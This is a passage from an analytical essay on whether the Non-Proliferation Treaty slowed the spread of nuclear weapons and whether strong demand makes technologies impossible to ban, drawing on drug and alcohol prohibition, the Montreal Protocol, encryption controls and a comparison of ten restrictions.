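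Because there have been only ten successes in eighty years, reclassifying one country changes a tenth of the evidence. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that a few such changes can alter a statistical study's findings.

### Did the treaty restrain countries or sort them?

Every country that has acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect in 1970 was outside the treaty at the time. India and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined only after dismantling its warheads, and North Korea had already announced its withdrawal. This pattern may be weaker evidence that the treaty works than it looks, because governments choose whether to join, and the same pattern could appear if the treaty had no effect.

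CSIS distinguishes three types of member. Some countries never wanted nuclear weapons and joined gladly, because membership brought them civilian technology and spared them criticism without changing their plans. Others wanted the bomb but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or for fear of becoming outcasts. Inspections and the threat of punishment then held them back. In the third type, one government joined and a later one regretted it. The new leaders could leave, but throwing out the inspectors would have revealed their intentions to every country able to stop them.

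The treaty does not restrain members that never wanted nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot reliably tell which members those are. A government that secretly wants the weapons has good reason to deny it, and neighbours may wrongly suspect a government that has no such ambition.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want the bomb, and that each of them has a 10 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, whether or not it joins the treaty. The other 80 never start one. If 75 of the uninterested countries and five of the interested ones join, the average yearly chance is 0.6 per cent for the 80 members and 7.5 per cent for the 20 non-members, 15 of which want the bomb. Members are then about one-twelfth as likely as non-members to start a programme, even though the treaty has had no effect.

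Countries do sort themselves to some extent when deciding whether to join nonproliferation treaties. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and found that those with military conflicts or nuclear resources were less likely to ratify the treaties. Countries in conflicts have the most reason to keep the option of a bomb open, and those with nuclear resources have the best means of building one.

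Sorting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the NPT's members have evidently included countries with nuclear ambitions. Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all did secret nuclear work while they belonged to it, and only North Korea has gone on to test a bomb. The treaty deserves some of the credit for the other four, since it gave inspectors a right to ask questions and other governments a recognised violation to punish. Military force also contributed, since Israel bombed Syria's reactor and Iraq lost a war.

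### Comparing like with like

In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for sorting. They used data for 1970 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. They estimated each country's preferences about the treaty, including how likely it was to ratify, from the country's characteristics. They then matched members with non-members that had very similar estimates and compared how often each group pursued the bomb. If two countries were equally inclined to join and only one did, a later difference in whether they pursued the bomb is more likely to come from membership.

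CSIS reports an estimate that a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a member. If these rates stayed constant and each year's chance were independent of the others, the probability of pursuing them at some point in ten years would be about 50 per cent for a country outside the treaty (1 − 0.9335^10) and about 11 per cent for a member (1 − 0.9886^10).

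Both rates are too high to describe the average country. At 1.14 per cent a year, a hundred members would have started about 34 programmes over thirty years, more than twice as many as Bleek counts in the whole nuclear age. The matched countries may have been more tempted than most to start a programme, or the yearly rates may include years in which a programme was already under way, in which case the ten-year probabilities are too high. The sixfold difference between the groups is more informative than either rate.

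That difference still depends on how well the matching captures what governments wanted. Two countries may have similar wealth, neighbours and alliances but leaders with very different private ambitions, which no dataset records. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, and their tests found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that it proves cause and effect.

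Comparing members with outsiders may also understate the regime's effect, because some of its tools work on outsiders too. Exporters refuse to sell sensitive equipment to countries that never signed, and the United States can threaten those countries with sanctions. In 1963 the CIA expected that a treaty would inhibit even countries that refused to sign it. Suppose the regime cut the yearly chance of pursuing the bomb from 8 per cent to 4 per cent for outsiders and to 1 per cent for members. A study comparing the two groups would find only the difference between 4 and 1 per cent and miss the fall from 8 to 4 that both groups shared.

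Earlier statistical work was less favourable to the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 studies, of which six had found that proliferation was lower among members and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. The seven are fairly weak evidence against the treaty, because so few countries have ever sought the bomb that a study can easily miss a real effect. The six favourable studies are weak evidence too, since researchers have largely the same few countries to work with and the 13 studies are therefore not independent tests.

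### Whether anyone can answer the question

CSIS suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question, one that no analysis of the available data can settle. The ideal experiment would rerun history without the NPT and count the nuclear states. The next best would assign membership by lottery, so that countries inside and outside the treaty would differ only by chance. In reality, governments chose whether to join for reasons closely tied to their nuclear plans.

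A statistician could separate the treaty's effect from countries' wish for a bomb by finding something that pushed countries to join but had no other connection with that wish. Nobody has yet found a convincing candidate. Pressure from a powerful ally, for example, doesn't qualify, because the ally usually also offers protection, which directly reduces the wish for a bomb.

Historians can instead study individual governments and ask what their leaders wanted before and after they signed. They face the same secrecy as the statisticians, but they can sometimes use archives and defectors' accounts. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards a bomb while they belonged to the NPT, and both stopped under American pressure. Their cases show that signing did not prove innocent intentions and did not by itself stop the work.

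Although the evidence does not identify the treaty's causal effect, it still allows a judgement about whether the treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In its companion essay on the arguments for and against the treaty, CSIS concludes that the NPT has probably made a bomb harder to build and a programme easier to stop. That seems right, given the matched comparison and the record of members that cheated and failed. The size of the effect, including the estimate of a sixfold difference, is much less certain.

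A treaty might slow the spread of nuclear weapons even if it attracted only countries that were already willing to forgo them. The political scientist Kaplow argues that several institutions of this kind can together provide information about what governments want. If a country has accepted the NPT, the Additional Protocol and a regional weapon-free zone, its neighbours have better grounds for believing that it doesn't want a bomb than if it had signed only the NPT. They then have less reason to want one themselves.

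### Other explanations for the slow spread

The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that the bomb spread slowly mainly because it is much less useful than people think. On this view, most governments sensibly chose not to spend their money on an expensive weapon they could hardly ever use.

The figures in the CIA estimate give this some support. A programme making one or two crude bombs a year would be fairly cheap, but one making 15 to 30 would cost $600 to $700 million before the first test, and modern missiles or bombers could add enormously to that. France had already spent $2.5 billion, at least two-thirds of it on military work. Robichaud also thinks that nuclear weapons have little military or political value for the vast majority of the treaty's members.

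Mueller's explanation works well for a country like Canada, which could have had a bomb early and didn't want one, but less well for South Korea and Taiwan, whose leaders wanted one enough to defy the United States, their protector, for years. How useful a bomb is to a country also depends on whether its neighbours have one and whether an ally will defend it, both of which the regime has tried to influence. If Mueller is right about most countries, however, governments have accepted great harm from sanctions and wars to prevent something that mostly wasn't going to happen.

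In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that many later nuclear weapons programmes went slowly or failed because of bad management. Rulers in states with weak institutions interfered with their scientists and engineers, demanded quick results and destroyed the professional culture that the work requires. Libya's long, unsuccessful effort fits this description well.

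Mismanagement can explain at most the six countries in Bleek's count that launched a programme without getting the bomb. It does little to explain the 15 that never launched one. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of export controls, which became much stricter in the same decades. A badly run laboratory may eventually succeed if it can order good parts from a foreign manufacturer, but it has much less room for mistakes if it has to rely on smugglers. Pakistan and North Korea, neither of them rich, got the bomb despite these controls.

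Part of the regime may have helped nuclear weapons spread. The NPT promises its members civilian nuclear technology, and Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance become more likely to start weapons programmes. Matthew Kroenig found in the same year that help with sensitive technology, such as enrichment and reprocessing, makes countries more likely to acquire the bomb. Yusuf also concludes that outside help has been a major factor in proliferation over the long term. The superpowers gave some countries technology while offering others protection or threatening to punish them, and Israel, Pakistan and North Korea later became suppliers.

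Miller's finding that nuclear energy programmes don't make countries more likely to seek the bomb is compatible with this, because the studies measure different things. A power station under inspection gives a government experience and trained staff, whereas a reprocessing plant gives it bomb material. Miller also attributes his result largely to intervention by governments that feared energy programmes would lead to weapons, so it doesn't support selling reactors without conditions.

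Alliances may have done more than the treaty. An American intelligence estimate of 1960 predicted that European countries able to build a bomb would not do so as long as they trusted the United States to defend them, and the CIA made a similar point about West Germany three years later. The Soviet Union kept its own allies from seeking the bomb. Both superpowers had selfish reasons for discouraging the spread of nuclear weapons. They wanted to keep their military advantage and their influence over allies, and according to *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the treaty's future, they also wanted to avoid being dragged into nuclear wars between weaker states.

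This explanation does not easily account for Sweden and Switzerland. Forecasters regularly listed both as able to build a bomb, and neither belonged to an alliance during the Cold War, yet both decided against building nuclear weapons. Alliances also cannot easily explain why Argentina and Brazil, or France and China with their existing arsenals, joined the NPT after the Cold War. CSIS concludes that the treaty's appeal must go beyond cooperation between the superpowers.

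For the countries that did depend on an ally, it may be a mistake to credit either the alliance or the treaty alone. West Germany could accept the NPT because it had American protection, and its signature gave the United States and West Germany's neighbours a promise they could check. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits treaties, American security commitments and penalties together for the good record so far, but finds new reasons to doubt that it will last.

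If these supports depend on each other, the record may be a poor guide to periods when one is missing. Fuhrmann and Lupu's data end in 2000, before North Korea left the treaty and before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Throughout the thirty years they cover, either both superpowers or the United States alone supported the regime, and *Durable institution under fire?* suggests that its success "may be a product of the times". Russia and China now oppose much of the enforcement, and voted against the IAEA Board's decision to report Iran to the Security Council, so a member's yearly chance of pursuing the bomb could be well above 1.14 per cent.

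## Whether human demand makes technologies inevitable

Most governments that could have built a bomb decided they had little use for one, so the slow spread of nuclear weapons is weak evidence about inventions that nearly everyone wants. People want health, comfort, power and safety, and inventors earn money and fame by serving those wants. If one country forbids a line of research, its scientists can emigrate, foreign rivals can take over the work, and smugglers can bring the results back in. The ban makes the invention more expensive, but people still want it for the same reasons. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, who listed about 40 large-scale bans from the past thousand years, concludes in *The Futility of Prohibition* that a technology banned in one place will flourish somewhere else, and that a ban can only postpone it.

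The objection is stronger over longer periods, because a ban fails if an inventor succeeds even once. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any one year has a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century (1 − 0.99^100).

### Completion, determinism and demand-pull

People who call a technology inevitable often slide between three claims that need different evidence: the completion conjecture, technological determinism and demand-pull.

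Bostrom's technology completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological effort stops. It concerns the very long run and leaves open which machines will provide those capabilities. Sandberg accepts that people will never build most possible machines, because the number of possible designs grows explosively with the number of parts. He thinks the relevant question is whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability it wanted, even if only one person or a small group wanted it.

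The conjecture has no deadline, which makes it nearly impossible to refute, since a believer can always reply that a capability people lack today will come later. Charles Babbage planned a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts accurately enough, but engineers built most of it only in 1991, decades after electronic computers had taken over its job. A believer can count this as a success, even though it took about 170 years.

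Technological determinism holds that each invention opens the way to the next, whatever anyone intends, and that society has to adapt to the results. Determinists point to simultaneous inventions such as the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. If several people are about to invent the same thing, stopping one of them achieves little. But Sandberg also describes "sleeping beauties", ideas that waited a long time for someone to invest in them. His example is the semaphore, which passes messages along a chain of towers. France built the first national network in the 1790s, almost two centuries after the telescope had made one practical. Sandberg takes the completion conjecture seriously without assuming determinism. He thinks technology is hard to steer because so many people make the decisions, and any large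 group includes some outliers.

Demand-pull is the claim, popular among economists, that what people will pay for sets the direction of invention. Critics of bans cite it to argue that technologies are inevitable, but it fits badly with determinism. If inventors work on what pays, a government can change what they invent by changing where the money goes. Demand makes a particular technology inevitable only if people want it strongly, no substitute would satisfy them, and policy cannot weaken their desire for it.

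### Evidence that inventors follow demand

Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) is the classic case for demand-pull, the view that demand drives invention. He counted American patents on equipment for industries such as the railways and compared them with what those industries spent on equipment. The two rose and fell together over decades, and after a slump, spending usually recovered before patents did. Schmookler concluded that the spending mostly caused the inventions. But a good invention also increases spending, so the correlation alone doesn't show which caused the other.

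Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, estimated how market size affects drug innovation by using a change that no drug company could have caused, the ageing of the American baby boomers. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how each category's potential market changed as the population aged and incomes grew. Over 30 years, the markets for drugs taken mostly by young people shrank, those for drugs taken by the middle-aged grew, and the number of new drugs in each category changed in the same direction. A 1 per cent increase in potential market size led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs, and between 4 and 6 per cent more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States.

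Acemoglu and Linn's estimates of how strongly new drugs respond to the size of the potential market look implausibly large. But a 1 per cent rise in the potential market seems to go with a rise of about 4 per cent in actual sales, so the number of new drugs increases roughly in proportion to what patients spend. They also found that companies respond to market changes 10 to 20 years ahead. A government that announces a ban firmly enough could therefore discourage research years before the ban takes effect.

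Their theoretical model gives a simple formula for the number of new drugs of one type that companies develop in a year:

n = δ × π − r

Here π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug of that type, δ is the average number of new drugs per dollar of research, and r is the interest rate. If the result is negative, n is zero. Suppose a new drug takes $100 million of research and the interest rate is 5 per cent. With a yearly profit of $10 million, n is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, or one new drug every 20 years. With a profit of $5 million, n is zero, because an investor could earn as much by lending the money.

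A prohibition can stop commercial research without eliminating the whole market. It can reduce π by closing off legal sales, or reduce δ by making materials and laboratories harder to get, until the research is no longer profitable. This reasoning applies to companies that want a profit, but a government that wants a weapon may carry on at a loss.

People's wants also have little effect on commercial inventors unless those people can pay. Acemoglu and Linn cite Michael Kremer's argument that companies do too little research on diseases such as malaria because most of the people who suffer from them are poor. Few human wishes are more basic than avoiding malaria, but that wish has not drawn in enough research on its own.

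Energy prices provide a second test. David Popp (2002) estimated that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices increases American patents for energy-saving technologies by about 0.6 per cent in the short run and 3.5 per cent in the long run. Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins (1999) found a similar shift in the air conditioners sold by Sears, the American department store. Between 1960 and 1980 they became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, their cost changed little but their efficiency improved a great deal. Engineers worked on air conditioners throughout, but prices changed which kind of improvement they made. Economists call such responses to prices, market size or rules induced innovation.

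In a 1979 review of the early demand-pull studies, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg argued that many of those studies confused demand, meaning what buyers will pay for at a given price, with human needs, which are practically unlimited. A need that has always existed cannot explain why an invention arrives in one decade rather than another. People wanted to survive infections for thousands of years before scientists learned enough about microbes to develop antibiotics. Mowery and Rosenberg concluded that invention depends on both a market and a technical opportunity.

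Part of this criticism does not apply to Acemoglu and Linn, because they measure spending rather than need and allow for some advances in science. The rest weakens the case that demand makes technologies inevitable. People in ancient Rome needed antibiotics, but need alone did not produce them. Governments that cannot reduce demand for a technology may still be able to withhold the means of developing it, as they try to do with bomb material.

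### How strong demand defeats a ban

Once a technology exists and people can buy it, a ban works mainly by raising its price. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, set out how this happens. An illegal seller has to pay for the goods, pay to hide from the police, and allow for the risk of losing the goods and suffering a penalty. If sellers compete, the price settles where they break even on average:

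P = (c + A + p × F) / (1 − p)

Suppose the goods cost $100 a unit (c), hiding them costs $10 (A), the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent (p), and the penalty is worth $250 a unit (F). The price is then (100 + 10 + 25) / 0.9, or $150, which is 50 per cent more than in a legal market. A seller who escapes makes $40 a unit and one who gets caught loses $360, so it takes the profit from nine successful sales to cover the loss from one arrest.

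The price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought changes when the price changes by 1 per cent, determines how much a higher price reduces use. The table starts with 1,000 units at $100 each and raises the price to $150, assuming constant elasticity.

| Elasticity | Units sold at $150 | Change in use | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 885 | −11% | $132,800 | +33% |
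| −0.5 | 816 | −18% | $122,500 | +22% |
| −1.5 | 544 | −46% | $81,600 | −18% |

With an elasticity of −0.3, tougher enforcement reduces use only a little, and the illegal trade takes in a third more money. Because sellers only break even on average, they spend the extra money on more couriers, guards and bribes, so the trade uses more resources. With an elasticity of −1.5, perhaps because buyers have a decent alternative, the same enforcement nearly halves use, and the trade uses fewer resources.

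Becker and colleagues put the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at about −0.5, though estimates vary widely because illegal sales are poorly recorded. At that figure, even if policing cost the government nothing, a war on drugs would make society better off only if drug use did others more than twice as much harm as the users gained from it. They also calculate that legalising drugs, taxing them and punishing only sellers who evade the tax could reduce use by more than the best possible ban, provided that legalisation doesn't itself greatly increase demand. A tax makes sense when each unit does a little harm, but it would be a poor way to control something that could kill a million people the first time anyone used it.

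American alcohol prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, is a famous example of demand undermining a ban. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, since there were no legal sales to count. Drinking first fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent within a few years. The initial drop shows that a ban can have a large effect before suppliers adapt. According to Becker and colleagues, most legal brewers and distillers left the business, and firms better at evading or bribing the police replaced them.

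Drinking hardly changed when Prohibition ended, and it took about another decade to return to its old level. This makes the ban's own effect harder to judge, since Americans may have stayed relatively sober after 1933 because the Depression had left them poor or because their habits had changed. The baseline before the ban is also uncertain. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, note that deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes, were already falling before 1920, and they estimate that national prohibition reduced them by only 10 to 20 per cent. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concludes that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it.

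Miron offered three possible explanations, and only one was strong demand. People may have cared little about the price, or the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as a forbidden pleasure. The third, and the one with some support in the data, is that Prohibition did not raise prices very much, perhaps because bootleggers could evade the law cheaply. In that case the ban was weak because enforcement was weak, and the example shows less about human wants than people usually suppose. Even Nadelmann, a leading critic of drug laws, accepts in *Nadelmann's Response* that Prohibition contributed to a decline in drinking, particularly among poorer Americans.

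Governments have been trying to suppress recreational drugs for much longer, and drug use remains widespread. In the formula, enforcement raises the reward for finding cheaper ways to produce drugs or better ways to hide them. Sandberg notes that criminals have found new ways of making fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and have designed new drugs that fall outside the wording of the law. Nadelmann (1991) observes in *Drug Prohibition in the United States* that when eradication succeeds in one country, producers emerge in others. The bans have also drastically reduced scientific research on the same drugs, because scientists, unlike smugglers, need permits and funding. A badly designed ban can therefore prevent much of a technology's benefit without preventing most of its harm.

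Even so, widespread use doesn't prove that a ban has no effect. The UN drug office (UNODC) argues in *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009) that illegality makes cocaine and heroin too scarce and expensive for most people in poor countries, so traffickers concentrate on rich ones. It notes that people in cocaine-producing countries use the drug less than half as much as people in many European countries. The office has an interest in defending the system it helps to run, but its argument relies on the same economics as those of its critics. Caulkins (2025), writing for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, similarly concludes that prohibitions on a range of goods often shrink the market, but cost taxpayers money, enrich criminals and can make what remains more harmful.

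Historically, some prohibitions have done far better than the one on drugs. Many states once sponsored piracy and took part in the slave trade. Campaigners and lawyers then redefined these as evils, governments criminalized them and signed treaties against them, and both survived only on a much smaller scale. In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) found that commitment and money do not guarantee such success, which also depends on how vulnerable an activity is to enforcement. He thought bans work badly against activities that need few resources and little skill, are easy to hide and are unlikely to be reported. They also work badly when consumer demand is substantial and resilient and no other product will readily satisfy it.

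### When a substitute will do

People usually want a technology for what it does, so they may give it up readily if something else does the same job. People who bought refrigerators in the 1980s wanted cold food, and most neither knew nor cared that the machines contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry also used in aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, which governments negotiated in 1987, required members to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998, restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and provided for a possible ban on imports of goods made with them. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

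Sceptics say the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the chemical industry already had replacements. Economic theory would also predict this, because countries that no authority can force to sign will agree only to what requires little sacrifice. If the sceptics are right, the protocol is a poor model for banning anything people would really miss.

Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested that account by counting how often American patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 molecules that experts considered the best replacements for CFCs. She compared them with chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Mentions of the 14 molecules were low and flat before 1987 and rose steeply afterwards. She estimates that the protocol increased patents by 400 per cent and articles by 500 per cent. When she weighted the comparison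 chemicals to resemble the replacements as closely as possible before the protocol, the increases were about 135 and 180 per cent. The effect is large by either method, but its estimated size depends heavily on the comparison.

Dugoua found a gradual rise in patents that became statistically significant in 1989, about when research begun after the Montreal Protocol would have started to produce them. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable, they would probably have filed a burst of patents in 1987 or 1988. Public alarm about ozone doesn't explain the rise very well either, because patents rose about as much for molecules that manufacturers didn't use in consumer goods.

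The sceptics are right that parts of the problem were easy. By 1978 the United States had banned CFCs in aerosols, where pump sprays could replace them, and the ban prompted almost no research. Factories could also cut emissions by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully. Chemists had known about many of the replacement molecules for decades, but they didn't know enough about the molecules' toxicity or how they would behave in a refrigerator, and engineers had to redesign equipment to use them. The treaty gave companies a reason to do this work.

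The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its members to cut CFCs by only half. As research made replacements cheaper, governments tightened the rules in 1990 and 1992 until they amounted to a complete ban. The cost of giving up CFCs fell because governments had begun to restrict them, which weakens the objection that demand is fixed. Other technologies that are hard to replace when a ban is proposed may also become easier to replace once restrictions begin.

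Substitutes can also cause new problems. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back on those too.

The market did more than prosecution to curb unauthorised sharing of music and films online. Governments and entertainment companies prosecuted file sharers worldwide without stopping the practice. Sandberg suggests that innovation in file sharing has slowed in recent years because convenient and fairly cheap streaming services competed with it. People still wanted films at home, and many were willing to pay a little to get them legally.

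### When few people want it, or policy changes what they want

After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning. Sandberg thinks the restriction has held simply because hardly anyone wants the technology. Parents who want a child related to them have other ways to have one, and few people seem to want a copy of themselves. The case gives no evidence that a ban would hold if millions of people wanted clones. It does show that people don't come to want everything that technical progress makes possible.

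Low demand gives less protection when one determined person can do the work. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. No popular movement had demanded this, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. If he had been experimenting with something that could spread by itself, punishing him afterwards would have done little good.

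Governments can also change demand. For example, they can make other states less likely to want a bomb by offering to defend them. Acemoglu and Linn cite research by Amy Finkelstein on American policies that made vaccines for particular diseases more profitable: a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all babies against hepatitis B, a 1993 decision by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to pay for flu vaccinations, and a 1986 fund that insured manufacturers against certain lawsuits. Companies responded by starting significantly more clinical trials for those vaccines. This suggests that governments can speed up protective technologies by paying for them, which is encouraging for anyone who wants those technologies to arrive before dangerous ones.

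Reducing people's desire for something harmful is harder. Becker and colleagues show that persuasion, such as the American "just say no" campaign against drugs, can be worth the money when a product is illegal, because every person it persuades reduces the cost of enforcement. Their model cannot show whether a particular campaign persuades anyone.

### What remains of the objection

The completion conjecture could be true, and none of the bans described here disproves it. But a ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would still last 100 years on average.

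Demand is a much more serious obstacle to prohibition when the harmful effect is what the user wants. Refrigerators can keep food cold without destroying ozone, but no harmless substitute will satisfy an army that wants to overpower its enemies. An army that only wants to be safe may accept protection instead. Outsiders can seldom be sure whether a government wants power or safety, and its leaders may want both.

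The studies of drugs and alcohol also measure success by how much consumption falls. A law that cuts drinking by 20 per cent prevents many deaths even if millions of people ignore it. For a technology that could kill millions in a single use, cutting the number of owners by 20 per cent would leave most of the danger, and cutting it by 90 per cent might too. If such a weapon were cheap enough for individuals to make, and one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. The weak demand that seems to have protected the world from human cloning would not be enough to protect it from that kind of technology.

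The comparison with drugs is too pessimistic in one respect. A person's desire for alcohol depends very little on whether strangers have it, but governments often want a weapon because a rival has it, as India seems to have done after China's nuclear test. A ban that most governments obey therefore reduces demand for the weapon, though one visible breach can increase that demand just when the ban looks least able to protect anyone.

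## What other bans show about when prohibition works

*The Futility of Prohibition* lists about 40 bans from a thousand years, covering every official order Kevin Kelly could find by a nation, a culture or a religious group against a specific technology. By his reckoning, a few lasted a century or more, including the Japanese shoguns' ban on guns (one century), Ming China's ban on exploration ships (three) and Italy's ban on silk reeling (two). But when he plotted each ban's length against the year it began, the later bans were shorter. He concluded that a ban lasts little longer than the technology would take to become obsolete.

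### The bans missing from Kelly's chart

Kelly's chart includes only bans that have ended, so a ban that began 20 years before he drew it could appear only if it had lasted less than 20 years, whereas a medieval ban could appear after lasting 500 years.

Suppose that governments impose ten bans in the same year. Thirty years later, five still stand and the other five have ended, after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. A chart like Kelly's would show only the ended bans, which lasted 16 years on average, so it would understate how long the ten bans last.

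A fairer estimate divides the total years that the ten bans have been in force by the number of endings. The five ended bans lasted 80 years in total and the five standing ones have lasted 150 so far, which gives one ending for every 46 years in force. This estimate, which assumes that a ban is equally likely to end at any age, is nearly three times the 16-year average for the ended bans alone.

Leaving out standing bans can also make bans seem to be getting shorter when they are not. Suppose that in every period half of all bans last 10 years and half last 100. On a chart drawn in 2010, bans from 1850 would average 55 years and bans from 1950 only 10, because the long ones from 1950 would still be in force and so left out.

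Some of the most important bans are still in effect. Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention 54 years ago, a ban on using weather modification as a weapon 49 years ago, and a ban on blinding lasers 31 years ago. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, writes that most of the evidence on global pauses comes from pauses that have lasted about 50 years. Many of those pauses are still in effect, so 50 years is a minimum for them.

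The chart's older entries are also uncertain. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, says Japan's ban on guns lasted 250 years, while Kelly says 100. Sandberg calls the content, length and effect of China's sea bans highly debatable. Officials aimed them mainly at pirates and rebels, and enforced them more strictly under some emperors than others.

A short ban has not necessarily failed, either. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017 after working out how to review such experiments. On a chart like Kelly's this would appear as a three-year ban, although it ended because officials had finished the work the pause was meant for.

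Kelly accepts that it is much harder to say whether bans work while they last. That takes a closer look at individual cases.

### Ten restrictions compared

| Technology | Kind of restriction | Chokepoint | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1972 treaty without inspections | Weak: weapons laboratories resemble civilian ones | Low in most states | No state admits to having them; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
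| Chemical weapons | 1993 treaty with inspections | Partial: many ingredients have civilian uses | Moderate | Most states gave them up; Syria used them |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 protocol, before any battlefield use | Weak: lasers are common | Low | Armies have largely complied |
| Weather modification in war | 1977 treaty | Weak | Low, because it worked badly | No army has a useful method |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' voluntary pause from 1974, then safety rules | Few laboratories knew the methods | High | Research resumed under the rules; Soviet scientists ignored the pause |
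| Editing human embryos for birth | National laws and professional norms | Weak: one team can do it | Low so far | One known violation, in 2018 |
| Encryption | US export controls | None once the methods were public | High and rising | The government dropped most controls by 2000 |
| Human challenge trials | Ethics boards' reluctance | Boards must approve trials | High for society, lower for drug companies | Rare |
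| Solar geoengineering | Scientific taboo and protests | Few scientists; outdoor tests are visible | Potentially huge, but not urgent | Little research before 2006 |
| Nuclear power | Costly safety rules, and bans in some countries | Large plants that need a licence | High | Building stalled in the United States but not in France |

The worst violation in the table is the Soviet Union's. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, for about two decades. Tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites worked on turning anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus into weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the deception in 1992. The convention created no inspection body, and a laboratory that grows germs for weapons can look much like one that grows them for vaccines. Even so, no government today admits to having biological weapons. Sandberg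 credits a strong taboo and broad political agreement, though he thinks the risk may be growing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who check that members destroy their stocks. It also sorts chemicals into three lists according to how much civilian use they have. Scharre and Lamberth think gas is useful in war, because the mere threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. They attribute armies' restraint largely to fear that the enemy would reply in kind. A ban that depends on this fear gives the least protection to people who can't retaliate. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but never used it against a power that could retaliate, and Syria's Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people because he feared no reprisal.

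The Red Cross praised the protocol on blinding lasers as the first time since 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before anyone used it in battle. But armies gave up little, because they may still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Weather warfare was even easier to give up, because cloud seeding, which American forces used during the Vietnam War, was limited and unreliable. Both bans are weak evidence that governments would renounce something they really wanted.

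In 1974, scientists gave up research they wanted to do when leading American biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Most laboratories respected the pause, but Soviet scientists continued experimenting. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed on stricter precautions for more hazardous experiments.

Sandberg thinks research and commercial development are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves. Researchers usually work openly in organisations that try to obey the law, and they depend on other people for money and prestige. Heninger adds that innovation usually clusters in a few cities, and that if regulation destroys a cluster, it doesn't usually reappear in another country. Russia and China relaxed their rules during the covid pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries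 did, but their vaccines worked less well. Heninger concludes that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading.

The American attempt to control encryption supports him. The government began to treat codes as munitions in 1954, and for two decades strong encryption was mostly the business of governments. Then banks and other companies needed it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and a practical system soon followed. Encryption code was hard to control because anyone could copy it for free. In the 1990s, opponents of the controls printed it in books and on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a strong encryption program on the internet. American software companies complained that they had to sell weaker products abroad.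 In 1996 a federal court ruled that the US constitution protects source code as speech, and by 2000 the government had removed most of the restrictions.

### Restraint without a treaty

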